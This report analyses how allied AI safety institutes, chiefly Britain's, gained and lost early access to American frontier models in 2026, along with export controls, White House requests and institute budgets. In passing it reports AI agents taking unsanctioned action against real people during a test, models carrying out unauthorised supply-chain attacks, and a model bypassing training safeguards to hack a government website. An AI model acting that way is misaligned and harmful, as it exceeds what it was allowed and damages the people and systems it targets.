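On 1 July the Commission said that the invitation to ENISA had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). The technology news site Techzine reports that Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US organisations even after Lutnick lifted the controls, and that ENISA received it in September, for defensive use only. Anthropic had said it was working with the US government to include international partners, so Washington still had a say over who got access next after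 the ban formally ended.

The table collects what is known about each body, with the date to which it applies.

| Body | Date in 2026 | Access |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute | By 13 April | Tested Mythos Preview |
| UK institute | Before 9 June | Tested Fable 5's safeguards before release |
| UK institute | 12 to 30 June | Directive covered its staff for Mythos 5 and Fable 5; actual effect unconfirmed |
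| EU AI Office | April | Did not say whether it had access |
| EU AI Office | 11 May | None, after weeks of requests by the Commission |
| ENISA | April | Declined to comment |
| ENISA | 1 June | Had an offer, with terms still open |
| ENISA | Probably 19 June | Learned that it would not get access |
| ENISA | 1 July | Still no effective access |
| BSI (Germany) | April | In talks with Anthropic; no testing |
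| KISA (South Korea) | 3 June | Ministry confirmed that it would have access |
| Canadian, Japanese and South Korean institutes | 1 June | Not among the bodies known to have access |

The table supports a limited conclusion about closeness. Before June, the ally with the strongest testing record and the more accommodating policy did best, though how much each contributed is unknown. During the directive, neither advantage appears to have helped. The outcomes for ENISA and the American companies also suggest that existing access to the model was more secure than promised access.

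### Britain and the middle powers

Britain had begun seeking AI security partners besides the United States before the directive. On 28 April Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said the UK would work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) quotes her as saying that many countries wanted to learn from the UK institute after its test of Mythos. She promised that in July Britain would publish best practice on evaluating models. She also said that none of this weakened Britain's "deep, close and enduring relationship" with the United States.

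Britain's approach was the mildest form of hedging. It kept its American ties and offered other countries its expertise, which gave it some standing with them. It could not offer them Mythos, because the model belonged to Anthropic. Germany's BSI, for example, could learn from the British how to test a model for hacking skills, but in April it did not have Mythos to test.

The directive strengthened the case for doing more. Mishcon de Reya argued that a legal or political dispute inside the United States could now cut off British users, even without hostility toward Britain. The firm noted that the British government had announced a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, but that no British model came close to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. In July, the European Commission produced an action plan on cybersecurity and AI. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, the plan aimed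 to strengthen European evaluation and create "structured mechanisms" for secure access to advanced systems.

The Network met in Seoul that month, alongside a large machine-learning conference, and completed its first best-practice document. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as guidance for third-party evaluators, or testers independent of the developer. The document extends the points members had agreed in San Diego, with advice on choosing benchmarks, keeping settings and scoring comparable, and logging and debugging the work. The members built on guidance from NIST, so the document still relied partly on American methods even though the US centre had reportedly lost permission to publish its own findings.

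Some members also published on questions the Network had left open. Singapore's institute wrote about testing a complete AI product rather than the model inside it. France's institute, INESIA, advised evaluators with little time, computing power or access to begin by asking what decision their test would inform and which results would change it. They could then start with light tests and go deeper only where these showed something. That advice suits most members, which have neither Britain's staff nor its relationships with developers.

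All ten members remained in the Network, including the United States, which a few weeks earlier had barred the nationals of the other nine from two American models. The British account of Seoul does not mention the directive or any arrangement for sharing unreleased models. Shared methods make members' results easier to compare, but each member still needs access to a model to apply them. Britain ran into this problem in September, when Anthropic left the British institute out of the testing of Mythos 5.1.

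## Britain's early access is withheld and restored, September to December 2026

On 16 June 2026, four days after the American export directive, a minister told the House of Lords that the UK institute had been one of a few organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release. Anthropic broke with that practice on 1 September, when it released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved American organisations only.

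The Financial Times reported in August that the Cabinet Office had already ordered an urgent assessment of what losing access to the newest models would mean for Britain, according to Minval Politika's Russian-language summary, *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*.

### Mythos 5.1 stays in the United States

Anthropic announced that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to include more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The company presented the model as its most advanced for life sciences and cybersecurity, and the model had looser safeguards than Anthropic's general products. The UK institute would particularly have wanted to examine it, because biology and hacking are two of the institute's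 main subjects.

The institute could not test the model later as a customer either, because Anthropic was not selling Mythos 5.1 to anyone outside the approved group.

The exclusion became public about a week later. On 9 September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit the model. A British government source told the Financial Times that the institute had definitely not tested it, and that national security officials feared this was the start of a trend. Some in Whitehall suspected, without confirmation, that Washington had asked Anthropic to hold the model back. Anthropic declined to comment.

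On 7 September Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business and trade committee, complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that a request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. Byrne asked for a reply by 15 September and did not mention Mythos in the letter (Byrne 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

In a letter to a parliamentary committee that month, De Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. Reporter.gr, a Greek site that relays Wall Street Journal reporting, infers that no AI safety body outside the United States had been able to test it before release.

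He also defended the institute's position. It had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, and its relationships with developers let it "test a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint. That is a more modest claim than saying it tests every leading model. Testing one strong model from each generation may be enough to show ministers what AI can now do, but it will not reveal weak safeguards in a model the institute has not tested.

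### The American request

Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to the UK institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Its head, Sean Cairncross, had reportedly told the US centre in June to pause its public reports. A British official confirmed Politico's account to Bloomberg, whose report appears in Business Standard. OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not reply.

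A senior US official explained to Politico that the administration wanted to review new models and secure American systems against them before the companies shared them with partners. The official said the administration applied this to OpenAI and Anthropic "because they're American companies" and that it had been "our policy with every new frontier model".

The stated reason makes sense for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in software. If a new model can break into American networks, the government has an interest in repairing them before more people get it. But giving a British government laboratory access is much less risky than a public release, and the institute could have helped to find the flaws. The institute had also worked closely with its American counterpart that summer, and its publications include their joint July assessment of the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a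 Chinese model.

The official's account of past policy is harder to accept. Trump had created his framework for early government access only on 2 June. The UK institute had tested Mythos Preview in April and Fable 5 before its release in June. American officials may have seen those models first, but there is no public evidence that Britain had to wait for them to finish.

The request applied the order of the June framework to Britain, with Washington reviewing models first and its partners afterwards. Formally, this only delayed British testing, but it could leave the British testers no time before release, because a developer in a hurry may release a model as soon as the American review ends.

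The request apparently carried no legal penalty, unlike the export directive in June. Anthropic still had strong reasons to comply. The US government had forced it to withdraw two models that summer, and the Financial Times reported that the company was preparing to go public within weeks.

### Burnham at the United Nations

The report embarrassed Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, who had spent that week in New York promoting the institute. He told audiences at the UN General Assembly that Britain could be an "honest broker" between countries on AI and wanted "a single set of global principles and standards". He proposed a leading role for the institute. Before meeting Trump on 22 September, he told reporters he was looking for the "sweet spot" between encouraging AI and keeping it safe.

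Trump dismissed the idea of worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme". Two days later Politico reported the White House's request. The date of the request is not known, so it is unclear whether Burnham knew about it when he met the president.

The British government made no public criticism. A spokesperson said the institute "continues to work closely" with the US government and with OpenAI and Anthropic, and officials played down the effect. Burnham needed US cooperation for both of his aims, because the United States is a member of the G20, the group of large economies that Britain was to chair in 2027, and the companies whose models he wanted to test were American. Britain's value as a broker also depended on its experience of testing the newest models, which the request threatened.

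### What Britain actually lost

Press accounts often treat three separate matters as one: Anthropic's decision on one model, the White House's request to two companies, and a general loss of access.

Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing Mythos 5.1, but its reason is uncertain. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* states that the request led to the decision. Politico wrote more cautiously that the company appeared to have followed the request so far. The request is a plausible cause, but Anthropic had excluded every foreign organisation, not only the UK institute, and it may have been limiting the model to satisfy Washington more generally after the events of June.

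The request is well documented, but later reports overstated it. Politico described a request to wait. LBC called it a "ban", and NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg story, described a policy that required White House approval.

The evidence for a general loss of access is the weakest. ITPro reported on 25 September that the institute would not get to test new OpenAI and Anthropic models. It linked the request to three models the companies had launched on 22 September, and described Anthropic's refusal as its second within a month. According to other outlets, Politico named Mythos 5.1 as the only model the institute had missed. Ministers never confirmed a wider loss.

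The table has gaps because the government makes early access difficult to check. In January an MP asked whether the institute had received early access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, as it had to Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government did not give a running commentary on models being tested.

| Model | Developer | What is public about British testing |
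|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | No testing before release on 1 September |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Tested before release in early September |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Not disclosed; released on 22 September |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | Not disclosed; released on 22 September |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Under test by 12 October |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Tested from 10 to 13 November, before release |

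Britain therefore lost early access to at least one model from one developer, and may have lost more for two or three weeks. The institute kept publishing in the meantime. On 28 September it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people install) more often than earlier OpenAI models.

### The reversal

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had withdrawn the request. American developers could again give the institute early access without getting into trouble with the White House, according to a Reuters summary in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The administration, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters.

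Kanishka Narayan, by then the AI minister, confirmed the news in a speech in London the next day. He said the government had been working with Washington "to retain access" for the institute, wording that avoided admitting that access had been lost. The Indian Express quotes him as saying that the institute's scientists were "now conducting rigorous evaluations of the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", but he did not name the other models.

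Narayan's example, a test of Google's Gemini, does little to show that OpenAI and Anthropic had resumed early access, because Politico had reported a request to those two companies and not to Google. Narayan also did not say whether the tests had begun before anyone outside Google could use the model.

Washington had withdrawn its objection, but Britain still had no right of access to models. Developers could still decline, as Anthropic had in September, and Washington could object again. When a Bloomberg reporter asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said he was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest generation, but that a country relying on another's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

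### Why Washington changed its mind

Washington has given no public reason for the reversal. The Telegraph credited lobbying by Narayan. He credited King Charles's September meeting at Dumfries House, the king's Scottish estate, and said it had helped ministers and technology executives to talk. The guests included Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, executives from OpenAI and Anthropic, an adviser to the Vatican, and the head of China's expert committee on AI governance.

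Both explanations come from people who gain if they are believed. A minister gets credit for winning the argument, and a government that wants to use the king's influence can show that it works. The Dumfries House meeting had taken place by 17 September, a week before the request became public. If the meeting helped, it probably did so indirectly, by giving executives a reason to tell the White House they wanted British testing to continue.

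American officials may have finished their review. They had asked the companies to wait until the government had tested the new models, so sharing could resume afterwards without any change of policy. The Telegraph nevertheless reported that Washington had reversed a decision.

The institute's own security may also have been a factor. During a routine test of hacking skills, it had discovered AI agents taking sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It disclosed the incident before the White House's request became public, and later published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack. An American official worried about giving powerful models to foreign testers could have cited the incident. On 1 October, ten days before the reversal, the institute described recent changes to make its tests more secure and the work that remained.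 No official on either side has publicly linked the institute's security to the withheld access, so the connection is a guess.

The US government was also paying more attention to AI incidents. On 9 October, Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models. Reuters interpreted this and the change on British testing as signs of a softer stance toward safety work. A government seeking information about incidents would have some use for an experienced foreign laboratory that finds them. Narayan's lobbying is still the best-documented cause, but the evidence for it comes only from the British side.

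### Whether Mythos 5.1 ever arrived

No public source shows that Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 to the UK institute. Narayan spoke of the latest generation of models, which could include Mythos 5.1. The institute's list of publications had no evaluation of the model by 25 November, although the institute does not publish all its evaluations.

Later official statements are no more specific. David Reed, an MP, asked the Foreign Office whether it had talked to Washington about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model, and about proposals to let the US government temporarily halt AI development on safety grounds. The minister Chris Elmore answered on 3 December that the institute had strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic, and was still testing the most capable models before release (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). He did not say whether those models included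 Anthropic's, or whether the two governments had discussed either subject.

Anthropic wrote to Byrne the next day to answer the committee's question about why a report by METR, an independent evaluation group, had redactions. The company had given METR access to internal data and documents to assess how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to supply the missing parts because they were commercially sensitive and could help rival developers. She accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify. She also wrote that Anthropic greatly valued its work with the institute, but did not mention Mythos 5.1. Little can be inferred from that omission, since Byrne had asked about METR.

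If Anthropic paused its next model, as Reed's question assumes, the institute had no new flagship from the company to test that autumn. It is therefore unclear whether the October reversal restored the institute's old relationship with Anthropic.

### Whether other allies faced the same request

Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 inside the United States, so every ally was excluded. The White House's request reportedly concerned only the British institute, but the reason the official gave would apply to any partner, and Politico's account refers to American partners in general.

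The most likely reason for the focus on Britain is that it had the most to lose. The Canadian, Japanese and South Korean institutes were not known to routinely test American models before release, so Washington had little to delay. The EU's position improved slightly that September, when its cybersecurity agency received Mythos 5 for defensive use, while Britain lacked access to the newer model.

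Bloomberg described the October change as preferential access for the UK institute, and no similar assurance to another ally was reported. Britain had agreed in May to share research findings with Australia's institute, and it issued a joint statement on AI safety and security with Germany on 30 June. Those partners could learn from what British testers found, but a special arrangement for Britain would not give them access to the models.

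### The GPT-6.2 Astra test

The best evidence that early access had resumed is a test whose results the institute published on 1 December. The institute tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, and OpenAI released the model in mid-November, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. It is not known whether the US government reviewed the model first.

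The test, called Zero Energy, simulates the computer network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months building it with SpecterOps, a security firm. The model's target was the scrambled form of an administrator's password, which it had to reach without human help. Unlike earlier tests of this kind, Zero Energy contained no deliberate weakness for the model to find. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design and found no complete route to that target.

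GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost about $168, and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, but it was slower and its median cost was $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model from July, failed every time. The institute had expected no model released in 2026 to pass. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," de Zoete told the Guardian, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

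Engadget's claim that the model "broke in" overstates the result. The models started inside the network, and a configuration error let them reach more internal systems than the testers had intended, though without passwords, as Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. No security team was watching for intruders, one standard Windows protection was off, and the software lacked recent security updates. The Jakarta Post reports that the institute still called the findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models had done original security research of a kind it had not seen before.

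OpenAI had given the institute's testers models without the safeguards against hacking that it puts on its public versions, so they could measure what the models were able to do, including tasks the public versions would refuse. Four days of testing in November led the National Cyber Security Centre to advise British organisations to treat any assessment of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

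The institute planned to run the test on other companies' models too. Testing an Anthropic model would be the clearest public sign that the September exclusion was over.

### The G20 plan and the Buckingham Palace principles

The institute's findings also became part of British diplomacy. On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that AI was approaching a dangerous "tipping point". He quoted a letter from the institute, which was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The institute also wrote that AI building better AI without human involvement had come much closer in recent months, and that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns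 AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that Burnham had spoken to Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Hassabis two days before.

A cyberattack had just forced some online services of Britain's work and pensions ministry offline, and Burnham told the MPs that the attackers had used AI tools. He wanted the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at its summit in the city on 27 and 28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists his four proposed safeguards:

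- people must stay in control of AI systems and be able to intervene;
- developers must be open about risks and report incidents;
- independent experts must be able to assess how well companies manage those risks;
- AI must benefit the public, for example in science and medicine.

Burnham offered the institute's help with independent assessment, which would require the access that Washington had interrupted in September. An agreement making such assessment routine would give Britain a firmer commitment than Narayan's assurances. But the United States would have to accept it, and Trump had written that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. By the time Burnham spoke, the US testing centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).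 "Super Intelligence" was Trump's preferred term.

Britain may do better with technical standards, which do not need a treaty. On 12 October, the day of Narayan's speech, the institute set out its view of the most urgent safety practices for developers. The government promised to publish proposals for international technical standards before the G20 leaders met in Miami in December 2026.

King Charles brought the companies together again on 4 December, when executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended the launch of the Dumfries House Principles for AI at Buckingham Palace, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). The ten principles include the view that AI developers and deployers should share "proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants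 set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that they also call for caution with the most advanced models and for people to remain responsible for the most serious decisions.

The Ditchley Foundation, which helped run the discussions, said the principles were not meant to prescribe a system of regulation. Neither newspaper mentions a promise to let governments test models before release. Companies could support the principles without giving the institute anything new, which may be why so many did. Burnham attended the launch and planned to present his own proposals in Florida later that month.

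## What each government paid for its institute

The UK Treasury funded the British institute, so the US government had no direct control over its budget, though it could interrupt the institute's access to American models. The other allied governments also funded their own institutes. American policy could affect this funding only indirectly, for example if a finance minister cut an institute's budget to please Trump or decided that an institute without access to the best models was not worth its cost.

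The table compares the six bodies. British financial years run from April to March.

| Body | Public funding | Period | Per year | Per year in US dollars | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | £100 million, for the taskforce that became the institute | From April 2023 | No annual split | No annual split | Not comparable |
| UK institute | £66 million | 2025/26 | £66 million | $88.6 million | Over 100 technical staff |
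| UK institute | £240 million | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60 million | $80.5 million | About 200 in total in 2026 |
| UK institute | £120 million more | Not stated | Depends on the period | $161 million in total | No target announced |
| Canadian institute | C$50 million | Five years from 2024/25 | C$10 million on average | About $7 million | No comparable figure |
| Japanese institute | No comparable figure | | | | About 30 in late 2025, with a plan to double |
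| South Korean institute | No comparable figure | | | | No comparable figure |
| EU AI Office | No comparable figure | | | | 145 in July 2026, 38 of them in the AI safety team |
| US centre | Up to $10 million | Fiscal year 2024 | $10 million, by later press accounts | $10 million | No comparable figure |

The sterling conversions use one exchange rate from October 2026, so that currency movements do not look like changes in funding. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* puts £120 million at $161 million, or about $1.342 to the pound. At that rate, £60 million is $80.5 million. The Canadian figure uses a rate of about C$1.37 to the US dollar, from spring 2024, when Ottawa announced the money.

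### The £240 million and the £66 million

Press accounts usually give two figures for the British institute's funding. A September 2026 column in Mint, for example, reported that the institute received £240 million from the government in 2025 and had an annual budget of about £66 million. At that annual rate, £240 million would last about 3.6 years, which matches no budget period.

In its research spending plan of 30 October 2025, DSIT (2025) allotted the institute £66 million for 2025/26. The £240 million covers the following four years at £60 million a year, bringing the five-year total to £306 million.

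The institute's annual budget was therefore due to fall by £6 million, or 9%, in April 2026 and then stay flat until March 2030. DSIT said in a footnote that the money reflected planned activity "to maintain current operations". But if inflation ran at 2% a year, the Bank of England's target, the £60 million budget for 2029/30 would buy about 16% less than the 2025/26 budget.

In the same plan, DSIT's research budget was to grow in real terms and total £58.5 billion over the four years, of which the institute would get 0.4%. The annual budget of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk science, was to rise from £184 million to £400 million. Of the nine organisations and programmes in the plan, only the institute and Britain's contribution to EU research programmes were to have smaller budgets in 2029/30 than in 2025/26. The EU contribution was to fall mostly for technical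 reasons, such as the end of a temporary guarantee scheme.

These are planned sums, and actual spending may differ. DSIT wrote that the figures should be treated as a guide, and that it would move money between years and take it from programmes that underspent or disappointed. DSIT's spending plan predates the institute's move to the Cabinet Office, which makes the figures harder to follow. The budget covers computing power and funding for outside researchers as well as salaries.

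The promise of multi-year funding predated the 2025 plan. In the founding paper of November 2023, while Biden was president, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government said it would continue the taskforce's 2024/25 level of funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money. Labour kept to the same timescale in its June 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years. The £240 million was part of £2 billion for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*.

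### Whether the £120 million was new

Shortly before his Budget of 28 October 2026, John Healey, the chancellor of the exchequer, announced "an additional £120 million" for the institute to test new AI systems, do research and develop technical standards (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 24 October 2026).

The Treasury did not say how many years the £120 million covers, although it did for some other sums. In the same release, the AI Economics Institute, a new body that studies AI's effect on jobs and growth, receives £23 million "over the next three years". Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), a trade magazine's account of the Budget, also reports the £120 million without a period.

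The annual increase depends on how long the institute takes to spend the money. Spending it evenly over the last three years of the existing plan, from April 2027 to March 2030, would raise the annual budget from £60 million to £100 million. Spread over five years, the same sum would add only £24 million a year. If the institute spends it all by March 2030, its four-year total will be £360 million, 50% more than DSIT had planned.

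"Additional" most naturally means that the institute will get £120 million on top of its £240 million, but ministers could have taken the money from another programme without increasing total government spending. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) describes all the policies in the Budget as "fully funded over the forecast", which runs to 2031/32. That describes the Budget's overall balance, so it would be true whether the £120 million was new spending or a reallocation. DSIT had room to reallocate money, because in October 2025 it had published the details of only £55.4 billion of its £58.5 billion research budget, leaving about £3 billion for programmes it had still to settle.

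The best outside evidence on whether the money is new comes from the trade body techUK. Its review, *Budget Bytes* (2026), describes the AI security funding as "new money" but says the government repackaged existing money for quantum technology. techUK had lobbied for a bigger institute budget and calls the award a "welcome win", so it had an interest in presenting the money as new. Its judgement still carries some weight because it was willing to say that the quantum money was old. The £120 million is probably new to the institute and may be new to the government. Ministers have not announced the period it covers.

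By techUK's count, AI security received more than £415 million, and 29% of that went to the institute. The largest item was £165 million for a biosecurity initiative, including a new laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. Professional Security also lists £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue.

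OpenAI and Anthropic offered the new laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, more than the government was adding to the institute's own budget. This tied the money for AI security to American companies even as ministers talked of depending on them less. Credits are worth less than cash because the laboratory can spend them only on the donor's products, and a developer might struggle to supply a model that Washington had restricted.

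### Canada

Canada set aside C$50 million over five years for its institute in the federal budget of April 2024, seven months before the institute opened. That averages C$10 million a year, about a tenth of the British institute's budget.

On 3 December 2026, Evan Solomon announced C$2 million for cyber defence research, equal to a fifth of the institute's average annual funding. This may be in addition to the institute's C$50 million or come out of it. The award of up to C$300 million that Canada and Germany promised in September is not institute funding, because it went to LawZero, a separate non-profit.

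### Japan, South Korea and the EU

The Japanese and South Korean institutes and the EU AI Office are parts of larger organisations, so their cash budgets are hard to separate from those of their hosts. The hosts can cover costs, such as buildings and some salaries, that a separate agency would have to show in its own accounts. Staff numbers are therefore a better guide to size, but they don't show whether a host's funding rose or fell from year to year.

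Japan's institute has roughly 30 staff. Doubling that number would still leave it far smaller than Britain's, and the prime minister's more ambitious suggestion, an institute close to the size of Britain's, would require it to grow nearly sevenfold. Both are hiring targets rather than budgets, and a government can miss a hiring target without formally cutting anything.

The Commission expected the EU AI Office to gain roughly 40 posts during 2027, which would take its staff from 145 to about 185, close to the British total. But many of the office's staff write guidance, promote AI or supervise other parts of the AI Act, so comparing totals overstates its testing capacity. Its 38-person safety team is the closest match to the British institute's technical staff, whom DSIT (2026) put at over 100 in its annual report for the year to March 2026. DSIT also reported that the institute had tested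 more than 30 of the most advanced models, about twice the number it had reported in November 2024.

South Korea's AI Basic Act gives its institute a statutory basis that the British, Canadian and Japanese institutes lack, but no fixed income. Article 12 allows the science minister to operate such an institute but does not require it, so a minister could keep it small or stop running it.

### The American $10 million

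Mint's column compares the British budget with "just $10 million a year" for the US centre. That figure matches the initial funding, when Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million for fiscal year 2024 on establishing what was then the US AI Safety Institute. Because that limit covered only one year, the figure is better read as a rough guide to the centre's scale than as an exact record of its spending since.

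On that measure, Britain planned to spend about eight times as much as the United States on its institute in 2026/27, before the October award. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026), a Bloomberg report, likewise calls the British institute the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates the newest models. The report's reprint mistakenly gives pounds as euros.

The budget gap makes US spending on AI testing look smaller than it is, because the NSA and other security agencies took on part of the work in 2026 and their spending on it is not public. American testers also had easier access to developers. Britain's larger budget paid for expertise that made its institute useful to American companies, but it did not give the institute the right to see their models.

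### Funding dates and political events

If closeness to Washington had protected the institutes' budgets, funding should have risen or held steady after an ally moved toward American positions, and fallen or stalled after it moved away. The table lists the main funding decisions and the events that came before them.

| Date | Decision | Relations with Washington | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
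| April 2025 | UK institute's £66 million year begins | Two months after Britain refused the Paris declaration and renamed the institute | Governments usually settle such budgets before the year starts |
| June 2025 | £240 million for the UK institute over four years | Same month as the renaming of the US centre | A spending review for every department |
| December 2025 | Japan plans to double its institute's staff | Two months after the technology agreement | New prime minister; first plan under the AI promotion law |
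| Summer 2026 | Commission expects about 40 more enforcement posts in 2027 | Trump threatening the EU over a fine on Google | New enforcement powers from August |
| 24 October 2026 | £120 million more for the UK institute | Two weeks after early access returned | New prime minister and chancellor; AI security incidents |
| 3 December 2026 | C$2 million for the Canadian institute's cyber defence research | Four months after Canada left trade talks | An AI-enabled attack on the government |

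Britain is the nearest thing to a direct test of whether adopting American wording affected funding, because ministers moved closer to that wording in the four months after the Paris summit and a spending settlement followed in June. The settlement gave the institute stable funding until 2030, which is valuable to a body that ministers can abolish without a vote. But the annual sum was lower than before, while DSIT's other organisations mostly got increases. The settlement looks more like an ordinary spending round, in which a body past its most expensive stage of growth received enough to carry on, than a reward for the institute's new image.

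The reason for the October 2026 award is less clear. It came 12 days after Kanishka Narayan announced that the institute was evaluating the newest models. *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), from the Emirati state news agency WAM, says the evaluations followed work with developers and the US government. Renewed access to the models would have made the £120 million request easier for the Treasury to defend, but 12 days is short for a Budget decision. techUK made its Budget submission in September, while the White House's request was still in force, so pressure for more money began before access returned.

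The loss of access could equally explain the award. Healey's package was meant in part to reduce Britain's dependence on other countries, and Narayan said when it was announced that "we cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas", which suggests the government was hedging. Both explanations could be true, since the interruption could have persuaded ministers to spend more and the restoration could have reassured them that the institute would have something to test.

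### The confounders

AI security incidents are the most serious rival explanation for the 2026 decisions. *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, presents the £120 million in the context of incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models. In September, it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website. On 22 October, two days before the Treasury's release, governments and companies shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. That was too late to have shaped the sum but early enough to help justify it. The new unit for rogue agents shows that ministers were responding to this kind of incident.

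The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that separate AI-assisted attacks had recently hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British department. This shared threat would push budgets up in London, Ottawa and Brussels whatever each thought of Washington, and budgets did rise roughly as expected.

Changes of leadership also complicate the comparison. Rachel Reeves was chancellor for the June 2025 settlement and Healey for the October 2026 award. Andy Burnham had become prime minister by then. He wanted the institute at the centre of his plans for the G20 and had a personal reason to fund it. Mark Carney inherited Canada's five-year allocation from Justin Trudeau, and Takaichi Sanae had been in office for about two months when Japan announced its expansion. New laws in Japan and the EU had also created work that needed staff.

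Timing is also a problem because governments commit money years ahead. The Canadian budget of 2024 and the British settlement of 2025 both covered periods extending well beyond the events that might have changed them, so a minister who disliked an institute's politics could have waited for the next spending round. Of the larger decisions, only the October 2026 award clearly came after the export directive and the access dispute.

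### Whether anyone lost money for diverging

No allied institute is documented as having lost money after its government moved away from the United States. Canada would be the most likely case, because it diverged from the United States on AI policy and also had a serious trade dispute with it. But its institute still had its five-year allocation and gained at least C$2 million in earmarked funding. The EU AI Office, the main target of American complaints, was planning to hire.

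The only published cut, from £66 million to £60 million, was to the British institute, whose government had done the most to match American wording. DSIT planned this small cut with the explicit aim of keeping current operations going, so it is not evidence that closeness to the US cost Britain money. Closeness did not secure growth either, since Britain's large increase came 16 months after the settlement that included the cut, when AI incidents had made it much easier to argue successfully for testing.

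## The arguments for staying close to Washington and for hedging toward Europe

Most of the public argument about the institutes has been about their access to models, not their funding. Politicians and commentators attribute that access to American goodwill, a wider circle of partners, skill at testing, or the law, and few cite only one of these.

### American goodwill

Britain's one major AI developer, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company, so the UK institute needs American consent to test most leading models early. Kanishka Narayan said in August 2026 that Britain's access before release was "really, really unique" and that only the United States had the same, according to ITPro's *Reports*. The argument for staying close to Washington is that Britain has access no other ally has and should avoid quarrelling with the government that can take it away.

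Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the UK institute, believes the relationship has deeper roots. He calls the partnership with the US government "very robust" in an article by Marta Granados Hernández for CEPA, a Washington think tank. Granados Hernández traces the partnership to the Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing group of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. She apparently wrote before the White House's September request, which she does not mention. The Five Eyes cannot be the whole explanation, because Canada is also a member and its institute had no comparable access.

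The way Washington loosened the June export directive is better evidence for staying close. Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Howard Lutnick's letter of 26 June lifted the licence requirement for a list of named organisations and their foreign employees. The list included only American organisations, but Lutnick could have readmitted British testers by adding their employer, so being on good terms with him was plainly worth something.

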